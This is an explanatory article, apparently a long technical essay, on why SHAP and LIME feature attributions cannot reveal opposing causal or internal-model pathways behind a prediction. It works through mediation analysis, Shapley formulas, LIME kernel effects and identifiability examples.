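# Why SHAP and LIME cannot separate opposing pathways behind a prediction, and what can

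## What it means for a variable to act through opposing pathways

A variable acts through opposing pathways when a change in it raises an outcome by one route and lowers the same outcome by another. For example, in a randomized trial in the 1990s, a steroid-prevention programme for high school football players called Adolescents Training and Learning to Avoid Steroids (ATLAS) lowered players' intentions to use anabolic steroids overall, with an estimated effect of −0.139. But it also gave players more reasons for using steroids, and players with more reasons had stronger intentions. In *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026) take the two parts of this effect from an analysis published in 2000, which are +0.042 through the added reasons and −0.181 through all other routes.

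The overall effect of −0.139 shows that the programme helped, but not that one part of it worked against the rest. If the next programme could teach the same material without adding reasons for use, and if the estimates are right, the effect would be −0.181, about 30% larger.

Explanations of machine-learning predictions can lose the same information. A predictive model takes in features, the input variables that describe a case (such as a patient's age or blood pressure), and returns a prediction, which Molnar's *Terminology* describes as the model's guess at the target value. In a black-box model, people can observe the inputs and outputs, but the inner workings are hidden or too complex to read. Two widely used methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), give each feature of such a model an attribution score, a signed number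 for how far that feature moved one prediction away from a reference value. SHAP averages the change in output as the feature joins different sets of other features, and LIME uses the coefficients of a simple model that it fits around the case. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) denotes the score for feature $x_i$ of an input $\mathbf{x}$ as $\phi_i(\mathbf{x})$. Each feature gets only one score per case, so if a feature pushes the prediction in two directions, the score combines both pushes.

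"Opposing functional pathways" has no standard definition in this setting. The closest established terms come from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides a variable's effect among the pathways it acts through.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A pathway is a route by which a change in a variable reaches the outcome, or reaches a model's output. A mediator is a variable that lies on a pathway between a cause and an outcome, as the reasons for use do in ATLAS. Kenny (2025), in an online guide to mediation analysis, sets out the linear case with a cause X, a mediator M and an outcome Y. Let $a$ be the effect of X on M, $b$ the effect of M on Y, and $c'$ the effect of X on Y that does not pass through M. Then $c'$ is the direct effect, the product $ab$ is the indirect effect, and the total effect is

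$$c = c' + ab.$$

When $c'$ and $ab$ have opposite signs, statisticians call this inconsistent mediation. The total effect is then smaller in magnitude than the sum of their magnitudes, and it is zero if their magnitudes are equal, however large they are.

In the textbook example, which dates from 1976, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses this example to show why someone would want to know the direct and indirect effects as well as the total. The total effect varies with marital status and other circumstances that change how likely women are to become pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship and carries over from one population to another.

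Pearl also gives definitions that do not assume linearity. Isolating a direct effect is easy to describe: change X, keep M where it was, and watch Y. No such trick exists for the indirect effect, because holding a variable still cannot shut off the direct route. Pearl's solution is to ask what would happen if M behaved as though X had changed while X itself stayed put. Write $x^*$ for the reference value of X, $x$ for the new value, and $M_x$ for the value M would take if X were $x$. Then

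$$\text{direct} = E[Y(x, M_{x^*})] - E[Y(x^*, M_{x^*})]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[Y(x^*, M_x)] - E[Y(x^*, M_{x^*})]$$

and the total effect is $E[Y(x, M_x)] - E[Y(x^*, M_{x^*})]$. In a linear model these reduce to $c'$, $ab$ and $c$ (for a one-unit change), and the parts add up.

Outside linear models, the direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect. Pearl imagines a drug that causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin only when treated with it. The drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The direct effect is zero because the drug fails without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without the drug. Yet the treated patient recovers. Kenny's guide defines the indirect effect with X (here, the drug) already at its new value, which forces the two parts to sum to the total, so the whole recovery counts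 as indirect. Both definitions are valid, because when the cause and the mediator work only in combination, part of the effect belongs to both routes and has to be assigned by convention.

What counts as "direct" also depends on the chosen mediator. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the direct effect as covering all pathways that avoid that mediator. The −0.181 in ATLAS therefore combines the effects of everything the programme did other than add reasons, and it could contain further opposing parts. In an invented example from Sium and colleagues, a treatment raises a risk by 0.60 through blood pressure, lowers it by 0.55 through inflammation, and raises it by 0.10 directly, for a total increase of 0.15. An analyst who had measured neither mediator would record a direct effect of 0.15 and see no sign of the opposing pathways.

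Opposing pathways can be harder to establish in real data. *Effectiveness of a school-based physical activity-related injury prevention program on risk behavior* reports a cluster-randomized trial of iPlay, a programme that, among other things, encouraged pupils to wear protective equipment. For leisure-time activities, better knowledge contributed +0.05 to the change in wearing it, while lower self-efficacy (pupils' confidence that they could do it), also a result of the programme, contributed −0.06. But the negative figure comes from analysing one mediator at a time. When the researchers put the mediators into a single model, the self-efficacy pathway was no longer statistically significant, so iPlay may have acted through opposing pathways, but the trial does not establish that it did.

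Some of the same caution applies to ATLAS. Randomization supports the total effect and the claim that the programme added reasons. It does not show that the reasons strengthened intentions, because nobody assigned reasons to players at random, and something else about a player could have produced both the reasons and the stronger intentions. Kenny lists four assumptions behind the simple linear split: M and Y have no such common cause, M affects Y and not the reverse, M is measured without error, and the effect of M on Y does not vary with X. Researchers often fail to address these assumptions. Kenny cites a review of 50 mediation studies published in 2002, of which only 7 mentioned confounding.

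### Routes in the world, routes in the model, and effects that change sign

So far, "pathway" has meant a causal route in the world. People who read explanations of predictions also come across the word, or the idea behind it, in two other settings, each tied to a different question.

For causal routes in the world, the reader wants to know what would happen to the outcome if somebody changed the variable, and by what route. According to Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, patients and doctors tend to want this from an explanation, but SHAP and LIME are poorly placed to provide it because they describe a model that has learned correlations. To demonstrate this, they simulated hospital patients for whom smoking causes hypertension and hypertension causes kidney disease. They trained a black-box model on 20,000 cases using four features: smoking, hypertension,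 age and insulin prescription. It predicted kidney disease well, with an AUROC of 0.80 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they computed SHAP scores, smoking ranked last of the four, because it added little information once the model had hypertension as an input. The ranking describes the model fairly, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge what smoking does to kidneys.

Rudin (2018) makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin considers the term misleading.

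Opposing pathways can also run inside the model. A feature may raise a neural network's output through some internal units and lower it through others. Tracing these pathways means finding which units carried the influence and what the output would have been without them. Component attribution, as Zhang and colleagues call it, gives scores to these internal parts, as other methods do to features. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of hidden units in ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 50,000 images. These units' activations are never negative, so activation alone doesn't show whether a unit pushes the network towards an answer or away from it. The opposition appeared only when they combined each unit's activation with its effect on the output. In the early layers, channels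 (sets of units that detect one pattern across the image) that pushed the output up strongly at some locations also tended to push it down strongly at others. This link was weaker in later layers. Summing a channel's contributions over all locations gives one net number, which can hide opposing effects just as a feature's score can.

A pathway inside a model need not match any pathway in the real world. A model can predict kidney disease well using calculations that don't resemble any process in the body, so even a perfect trace of those calculations would not answer a patient's question about smoking.

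In the remaining case, the sign of a variable's effect depends on the value of another variable. *Gefitinib or carboplatin-paclitaxel in pulmonary adenocarcinoma* (Mok et al., 2009) compared the drug gefitinib with chemotherapy as a first treatment for a type of lung cancer. Among patients whose tumours had an EGFR gene mutation, the hazard ratio for progression or death with gefitinib was 0.48, roughly half the rate under chemotherapy. Among those who tested negative for the mutation, it was 2.85. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls an interaction qualitative when a treatment helps one subgroup and is ineffective or harmful in another. In a quantitative interaction, the treatment helps everyone but by different amounts, as tamoxifen does in early breast cancer.

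In the gefitinib result, the effects with opposite signs occur in different patients. This differs from inconsistent mediation, although in both cases opposing effects shrink an average. The drug does not cause the mutation, so the mutation is not a mediator, and these results do not imply that two pathways cancel within any one patient. Readers need to know which kind of case they have, and splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts would not show this.

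### A running example

A system with known coefficients makes it possible to check an explanation against the truth. This one comes from a simulation by Sium and colleagues, who chose the numbers so that the two routes almost cancel. X has mean 0 and variance 1, and

$$M = 0.5X + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = 0.4X - 0.76M + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where the two noise terms are independent of X and of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

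If X rises by one unit while M is held fixed, Y rises by 0.4, which is the direct effect. If X is held fixed and M rises by 0.5, the amount a one-unit rise in X would have produced, Y changes by −0.76 × 0.5 = −0.38, which is the indirect effect. When X rises by one unit and M is free to respond, both effects occur and Y rises by only 0.02. The correlation between X and Y is about 0.016, so an analyst who screened variables by their correlation with the outcome would almost certainly discard X, even though it affects Y substantially through both pathways.

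The case to explain has x = 1 and m = 0.5. This is the average value of the mediator M when x = 1, so chance has not shifted it. We assume the model has learned the outcome equation exactly, $f(x, m) = 0.4x - 0.76m$, so that a bad explanation can't be blamed on poor fit. The model predicts 0.4 − 0.38 = 0.02 for this case, compared with an average prediction of 0.

The model receives X and M as separate inputs, and nothing inside $f$ updates M when X changes, even though X affects M in the world. Somebody who edits x in the input and leaves m alone therefore sees only the effect of the direct pathway.

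### What an explanation would have to contain

To separate the pathways, an explanation would have to give the sign and size of each one, here +0.4 for the direct effect of X and −0.38 for its effect through M. These add up to 0.02, but the total alone is not enough to recover them. Both effects are measured relative to a reference value (here x = 0) and would change with a different reference.

Analysts choose how to divide an effect into routes. Sium and colleagues note that splitting one indirect pathway into two of opposite sign makes the system look more conflicted without changing the total effect, and they ask analysts to justify the division on substantive grounds and state it openly. They also ask analysts to state the scale, because effects on a binary outcome can look different as risk differences and as ratios. If the effect of X also depended on another variable, as gefitinib's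 does on the EGFR mutation, the entries in the list of routes would need to include that variable's value. An explanation that traced routes through a network's internal units would have to name those units, and analysts could not present its entries as effects in the world without separate evidence that the two correspond.

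## What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP and LIME both explain a prediction by running the model on altered versions of the case and recording how the output changes. Neither method examines the model's internal computations. They differ in how they alter the case and combine the results.

### SHAP: an average over coalitions

SHAP borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed different amounts. Several researchers had already applied the rule to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these methods under one definition and named it SHAP. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A coalition is a set $S$ of features treated as known while the others are treated as unknown, and its value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only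 those features are known. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is feature $i$'s contribution to coalition $S$, which is the change in average output when $i$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. So the Shapley value is the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, each with weight 1/2.

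In its most common form, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a baseline, usually a sample of rows from the training data.
2. Pick a coalition. Keep its features at the case's values, fill in the others from the baseline rows, run the model on each completed row, and average the outputs. This gives $v(S)$.
3. Add feature $i$ to the coalition and do the same again. The difference is $i$'s contribution to that coalition.
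4. Repeat for every coalition that lacks $i$, and take the weighted average of the contributions.

The scores have an additivity property. Together with the average prediction, they sum to the prediction for the case:

$$f(x) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i} \phi_i.$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sets out the other axioms. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that contribute equally to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity requires that if a model is the sum of two other models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies all the axioms. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different set, which includes consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the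 model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

This uniqueness, often cited as a reason to trust SHAP, holds only for a given way of computing $v(S)$, and there is more than one. Linearity also makes opposing contributions cancel. If a model adds the outputs of two components, and a feature scores +3 in one and −3 in the other, linearity requires a final score of 0. The cancellation follows from the axioms, so it would remain even if the scores were calculated exactly.

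Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, and 20 features already have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation in the 2017 paper, therefore uses only a sample of them. It codes each coalition as a row of ones (known) and zeros (unknown) and fits a linear regression to the values $v(S)$, giving coalition $S$ the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

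The weight is largest for coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the features. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition. For models built from decision trees, another algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the scores from the structure of the trees, without sampling.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

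Most models cannot run with a blank input, so SHAP has to put something in place of the unknown features. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws them from their own distribution and ignores what the known features imply about them. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features. If $x_S$ stands for the case's values of the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones, the two coalition values are

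$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

They agree when the features are independent and generally differ when they are not.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version, but Kernel SHAP approximates it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out this mismatch in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Sarpong and Commey still list the marginal version as Kernel SHAP's default, while TreeSHAP offers a marginal version and one that approximates the conditional. The term "SHAP values" in a paper may therefore refer to either version, and the survey recommends that researchers specify which.

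Each version has a drawback. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. Filling in the third at random almost always breaks that relation, so the score depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem with two correlated features. Attackers can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves fairly on the artificial ones, so that the explanation hides the discrimination.

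Conditional SHAP uses realistic inputs, but it requires estimating how every set of features depends on every other. It can also give credit to a feature the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, but conditional SHAP gave it some credit because body mass index carries information about the features the model does use.

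The paper recommends using marginal scores to describe the model and conditional scores to describe the data, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and reset the features to their means in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This test is close to circular, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change in output from resetting a feature to its mean. The second experiment is more informative. The researchers used real expression data on 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them, then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

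### Three scores for one variable

In the running example, the model is $f(x, m) = 0.4x - 0.76m$ and the case has x = 1 and m = 0.5. The conditional values below also assume that X and the noise terms have normal distributions.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| M only | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| X and M | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the marginal column, X adds 0.40 whether it joins first (from 0 to 0.40) or second (from −0.38 to 0.02). X's score is therefore 0.40, and M's is −0.38. Both scores match the general formula for linear models, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

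In the conditional column, each feature's contribution depends on which one joins first. When X joins first, knowing that x = 1 also raises the expected value of M to 0.5, so the average output moves only from 0 to 0.02. Adding M then changes nothing. When M joins first, the expected value of X given m = 0.5 is about 0.2, so the average output is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.38 = −0.30. Learning that x = 1 then adds 0.32. Each score is the average over the two orders, which is 0.17 for X (from 0.02 and 0.32) and −0.15 for M (from −0.30 and 0).

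Now suppose the analyst trains a model on X alone. The best prediction of Y from X is 0.02x, since X's two effects on Y almost cancel. Both versions of SHAP give X a score of 0.02 because there are no other features to average over.

X can score 0.40, 0.17 or 0.02 for the same person in the same world, and none of these scores is a mistake. The 0.40 equals the direct effect, because marginal SHAP changes x in the model's input and leaves m unchanged. The 0.02 equals the total effect, because a model without M counts M's effect as part of X's. The 0.17 mixes the two kinds of comparison, and no change anyone could make to X would change the outcome by that amount.

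In the running example, the two marginal SHAP scores, +0.40 and −0.38, equal the direct and indirect effects of X only because m has exactly the value that X would have produced. The −0.38 is M's score and depends only on the value of M. If x = 0 and m = 0.5, X is at its reference value and has no effect through M, yet M still scores −0.38. If x = 1 and m = 1.5, M scores −1.14, while the effect of X through M is still −0.38. The scores contain no information about where M's value came from, and no refinement of them can add it, as the next section proves.

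### Opposition within one feature

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP contribution is the same in every coalition, so averaging loses no information. In other models, a single feature can push the prediction both up and down. The simplest example is a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, explained at (1,1), where both inputs are on, against the baseline (0,0).

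If the first input is added before the second, the output rises from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. If it is added after, the second is already on, and the output falls from 1 to 0, a contribution of −1. The average is 0. The same is true for the second input, so both Shapley values are 0, as they would be if the model ignored both inputs. Additivity still holds, since the prediction and the baseline output are both 0.

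Step 3 of the calculation produced the opposing contributions, but step 4 averaged them into a single value. An analyst could keep the separate contributions. Interaction scores, covered in a later section, are a systematic way to keep part of them.

Partial cancellation is harder to spot because the attribution that remains looks ordinary. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom contributes +5 if it joins first and −3 if it joins second, so its attribution is the average, +1. Each symptom makes the patient much worse alone and better when the other is present, but a reader who saw only the attributions would think that both make the patient slightly worse.

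The paper uses this example to argue for SHAP. When 30 people divided the credit for the sickness score between the symptoms, their answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or a third method. This is evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, but only weak evidence that the result explains the model, because the task asked people to share out a total, so they had little chance to report that a symptom pushed the score both up and down.

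Averaging can also hide differences between features. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with a mean of zero. Every coalition except the full one has a value of 0, so SHAP divides the prediction equally. If the inputs are 1 and 10, the prediction is 10 and each feature scores 5.

### Charts over many cases

Analysts often describe a whole model by combining the scores from many cases. A common chart shows each feature's mean absolute score as a bar. In the running example with marginal SHAP, the bars would be about 0.32 for X and 0.68 for M. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, so a feature that helps half the population and harms the other half still gets a long bar. The chart does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, or for whom.

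A beeswarm chart keeps more detail by drawing one dot per person for each feature. The dot's horizontal position shows the score, and its colour shows the feature's value. In the running example, high values of X would lie on the right and low values on the left, while M would show the reverse. If a feature's effect changes sign with context, dots of the same colour can appear on both sides of zero. The reader can then see that something else influences the feature's effect, but can't identify it from the chart.

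Both charts plot finished scores, so the beeswarm shows a person whose +1 and −1 have cancelled as a dot at zero, the same as a person for whom the feature had no effect. In the "exactly one is on" model with baseline (0,0), people whose first input is on get a dot for that input at 1 if their second input is off and at 0 if it is on. A careful reader would notice this split and suspect an interaction. The bar chart would show only an average for each input, which is 0.25 if all four combinations are equally common.

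### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far away, while LIME describes how the model behaves near the case, so the two can give quite different impressions. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the curve $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the feature's SHAP score is +2. A person who read this as "more is better" and increased x would lower the prediction, because the curve peaks at x = 1. A method that measured the slope there would give 0, which does not suggest that increasing x would raise the prediction.

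The definition of LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME looks for a surrogate model $g$, a simple model that imitates the complex model $f$ close to the case $x$:

$$\text{explanation}(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The sum is a weighted squared error, which is small when $g$ matches $f$ on inputs $z$ near the case. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of the surrogate, for instance with the number of features it uses. $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, usually linear models. The algorithm has five steps:

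1. Describe the case in terms a person can read, which the paper calls an interpretable representation. For a text this is a list of words that are present or absent, and for an image a set of patches that are visible or greyed out. In the formula, $z'$ is this readable version of $z$.
2. Create perturbed copies of the case by removing words, hiding patches or changing values.
3. Run the black-box model on each copy.
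4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using a proximity kernel such as $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
5. Fit the surrogate to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the attribution scores.

Kernel SHAP follows the same procedure but uses the Shapley weights instead of the proximity kernel. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as a heuristic choice. With those weights, the coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

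LIME can be very useful for its intended purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed this defect in the data, which the accuracy figure did not show.

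They also note that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples and showing the user the result.

### LIME on the examples

The model in the running example is linear, so a LIME surrogate fitted to the raw values without a penalty reproduces it exactly at any kernel width, with coefficients of 0.4 for X and −0.76 for M. Each coefficient is the change in output per unit of the feature. Multiplying each one by the case's distance from that feature's mean gives 0.40 for X and −0.38 for M, the same as marginal SHAP.

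LIME can lose opposing effects when it fits a straight line to a curve. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and LIME explains the prediction at x = 0, with perturbed samples spread evenly on both sides. The function falls as x increases toward 0 and rises beyond it, so the best-fitting line is flat. LIME therefore reports a coefficient of 0 at any kernel width, even though the feature completely determines the output.

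Away from 0, the width does matter. The analysis in Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, makes the answer easy to calculate. They write the kernel as $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, with width $\nu$. If the samples come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the fitted slope of $x^2$ at a point $c$ is

$$\frac{2c}{1+\nu^2}.$$

At c = 1 the true slope is 2. LIME gives 1.98 with a kernel width of 0.1, 1 with a width of 1, and 0.2 with a width of 3. A wider kernel includes more of the falling half of the curve, which cancels more of the rising half. Even the zero slope at x = 0 depends on the samples being centred there. If their mean were 1, a kernel width of 1 would give a slope of 1.

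LIME can also give different values from SHAP for the model that outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. Suppose LIME tries all four on/off combinations around the case (1,1), with a weight of 1 on the case itself, 0.5 on each copy with one input removed, and 0.25 on the copy with both removed. Each input then gets a coefficient of −1/3. With equal weights the coefficients would be 0, like the Shapley values, and with a very narrow kernel they would approach −1. The narrow-kernel coefficients correctly show that removing either input from this case raises the output, but they don't show that turning on an input raises the output when the other is off.

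For tabular data, the standard LIME software by default sorts each numeric feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data. The surrogate then uses only whether each of a sample's values falls in the same bin as the case's value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, for an additive model, each coefficient compares the feature's average contribution inside the case's bin with its average contribution in the other bins. In the running example, x = 1 falls in the top quarter of X and gets a coefficient of about 0.7, while M is in its third quarter and gets about −0.37. The explanation would be the same for x = 0.7 and x = 3, but it could change completely when a value crosses the edge of a bin.

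With bins, the kernel width can even change the sign of a coefficient. *Explaining the Explainer* studies a variant of LIME that uses bins but weights samples by their actual distance from the case, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an important feature of a linear model can vanish from the explanation at certain widths. Their formula gives the following coefficients for M in the running example, where the model's true slope is −0.76 throughout:

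| Kernel width | LIME coefficient for M |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.18 |
| 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.11 |
| Very wide | −0.37 |

The bin for M runs from 0 to about 0.75, and the case, at 0.5, lies nearer the top. With a narrow kernel, most of the heavily weighted samples outside the bin are just above it. Samples inside the bin therefore tend to have a lower M and a higher output, which makes the coefficient positive. By default, the software weights samples by how many bins they share with the case, which removes the problem for linear models. For other models, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the default coefficients can also vanish at certain widths. LIME for text is sensitive to the width too. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) identifies the width as the method's main free parameter and notes that other settings can give different coefficients.

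The sign of a feature's coefficient can depend on which model is being explained. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model on data from 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to recognize who had had a heart attack. The four were about equally accurate. For the same person, LIME counted alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two. LIME may have described all four correctly, since models can reach similar accuracy by using correlated features in different ways. But someone who saw only one explanation might easily have mistaken it for a fact about alcohol and heart attacks.

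### Approximation error

The SHAP figures so far have been exact. With hundreds of features, the software has to approximate them, and the error can be large. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, measured this error on networks where part of the right answer is known. Their networks recognize handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the connection weights are limited to 0 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1. Some pixels have a weight of 0 to every unit in the hidden layer, the layer between the input and the output, so they cannot affect the output.

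The researchers ran the standard SHAP software and counted a pixel as relevant if its score was further from zero than a fixed threshold. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. The share fell as the sample grew:

| Sample size | Relevant pixels with no connection | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46% | 38 seconds |
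| 1,000,000 | 37% | 174 seconds |

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, whose guarantee covers the full average over coalitions. If the model ignores a pixel, making that pixel known never changes the marginal value of any coalition, so its exact marginal score is zero. But an image with 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ coalitions, and a million samples cover only a tiny fraction of them. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that Kernel SHAP equals the Shapley values only when the regression includes every coalition.

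A regression on a random sample of coalitions can easily give credit to a disconnected pixel. That pixel will happen to be known slightly more often when some influential pixel is known, so the regression assigns it part of the influential pixel's effect. An approximation that instead switches one pixel at a time and keeps the rest of the image fixed would give a disconnected pixel exactly zero at any sample size.

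Kar and colleagues do not name the approximation they used or the value of their threshold, so the 47% is hard to apply to other settings. A higher threshold would probably have excluded many of the small, accidental scores. Sampling error would produce a fall like the one from 57% to 37%, but a share of 37% after a million samples may also have other causes. One possible cause is a conditional calculation, which can give a disconnected pixel a score because it is correlated with its neighbours, as happened with body mass index in the mortality model. Analysts can estimate the noise in their own scores by adding a column of random numbers that the model does not use. The column's exact score is zero under both versions of SHAP, so any other score it receives is noise.

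## Why the scores do not determine the pathway

An analyst cannot recover the pathways even from exact scores, because SHAP and LIME use too little information to calculate them. Both use the model's outputs. SHAP also uses a distribution for filling in the unknown features, and LIME uses settings such as the kernel width and a distribution for drawing the perturbed copies. Neither uses information about how the model computes its outputs or which features cause which.

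Write $\Phi(f, P, x)$ for the scores, where $f$ is the model's input-output function, $P$ is the distribution of inputs, $x$ is the case, and the settings stay fixed. The argument then has three steps:

1. Suppose that some rule turns the scores into the correct list of pathway effects in every situation.
2. Find two situations that have the same $f$, $P$ and $x$ but different pathways. Their scores are equal, because the same things go into the calculation both times.
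3. The rule receives equal scores in the two situations, so it returns the same list for both. The correct lists differ, so the rule is wrong at least once, which contradicts step 1.

LIME and most SHAP software draw random samples, so the scores vary a little from run to run. The rule still can't distinguish the two situations, because the samples come from the same distribution in both, and averaging over any number of runs doesn't change that.

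The argument requires that such pairs of situations exist, and they do, both for pathways inside a model and for pathways in the world.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units. Such a unit computes ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose network A has two of these units and computes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), while network B has one and computes ReLU(x). When x is zero or negative, both networks output 0. When x is positive, both output x, because A computes 3x − 2x.

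At x = 1, compared with the baseline x = 0, one unit in network A raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 2. In network B, a single route raises it by 1. SHAP gives x a score of 1 in both cases, and LIME fits the same line to both. A network that computed ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(999x) would get the same scores, so the scores put no upper bound on how much opposition a network contains.

The difference between A and B can matter in practice. For example, removing A's second unit to make the network smaller would triple its output at x = 1.

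The argument requires the two functions to be equal on every possible input, not just on the available data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models with equivalent predictions and finds large differences in attribution between types of model, such as trees and linear models. This doesn't conflict with the argument, because two models can agree on a dataset and still differ on the artificial inputs that marginal SHAP creates.

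Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no explanation method restricted to inputs and outputs can certify that a model reasons fairly. Their proof uses an unfair model that behaves like a fair one on the inputs the auditor's method tries, but unfairly on real applicants. An auditor could tell these two models apart by running the unfair one on enough real applicants, so they are a weaker pair than networks A and B, which no amount of testing would separate.

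### Three worlds that produce the same data

In the running example, X causes M. Now reverse the arrow, so that M comes first, with variance 1.25, and

$$X = 0.4M + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = 0.4X - 0.76M + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $\varepsilon_X$ has variance 0.8 and all the variables are normal with mean 0. The outcome equation is the same as before. X still has variance 0.4² × 1.25 + 0.8 = 1, and its covariance with M is still 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. For normal variables, these numbers fix the whole joint distribution, so no dataset, however large, could show which way the arrow runs.

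A third possibility is that a hidden common cause, U, produces the correlation and neither feature affects the other. If U has variance 1, and X and M each equal about 0.71U plus independent noise with variance 0.5 for X and 0.75 for M, the joint distribution is again the same.

The table shows what a one-unit change in each variable would do to Y.

| World | X: direct | X: through M | X: total | M: direct | M: through X | M: total |
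|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes M | +0.40 | −0.38 | +0.02 | −0.76 | none | −0.76 |
| M causes X | +0.40 | none | +0.40 | −0.76 | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Hidden common cause | +0.40 | none | +0.40 | −0.76 | none | −0.76 |

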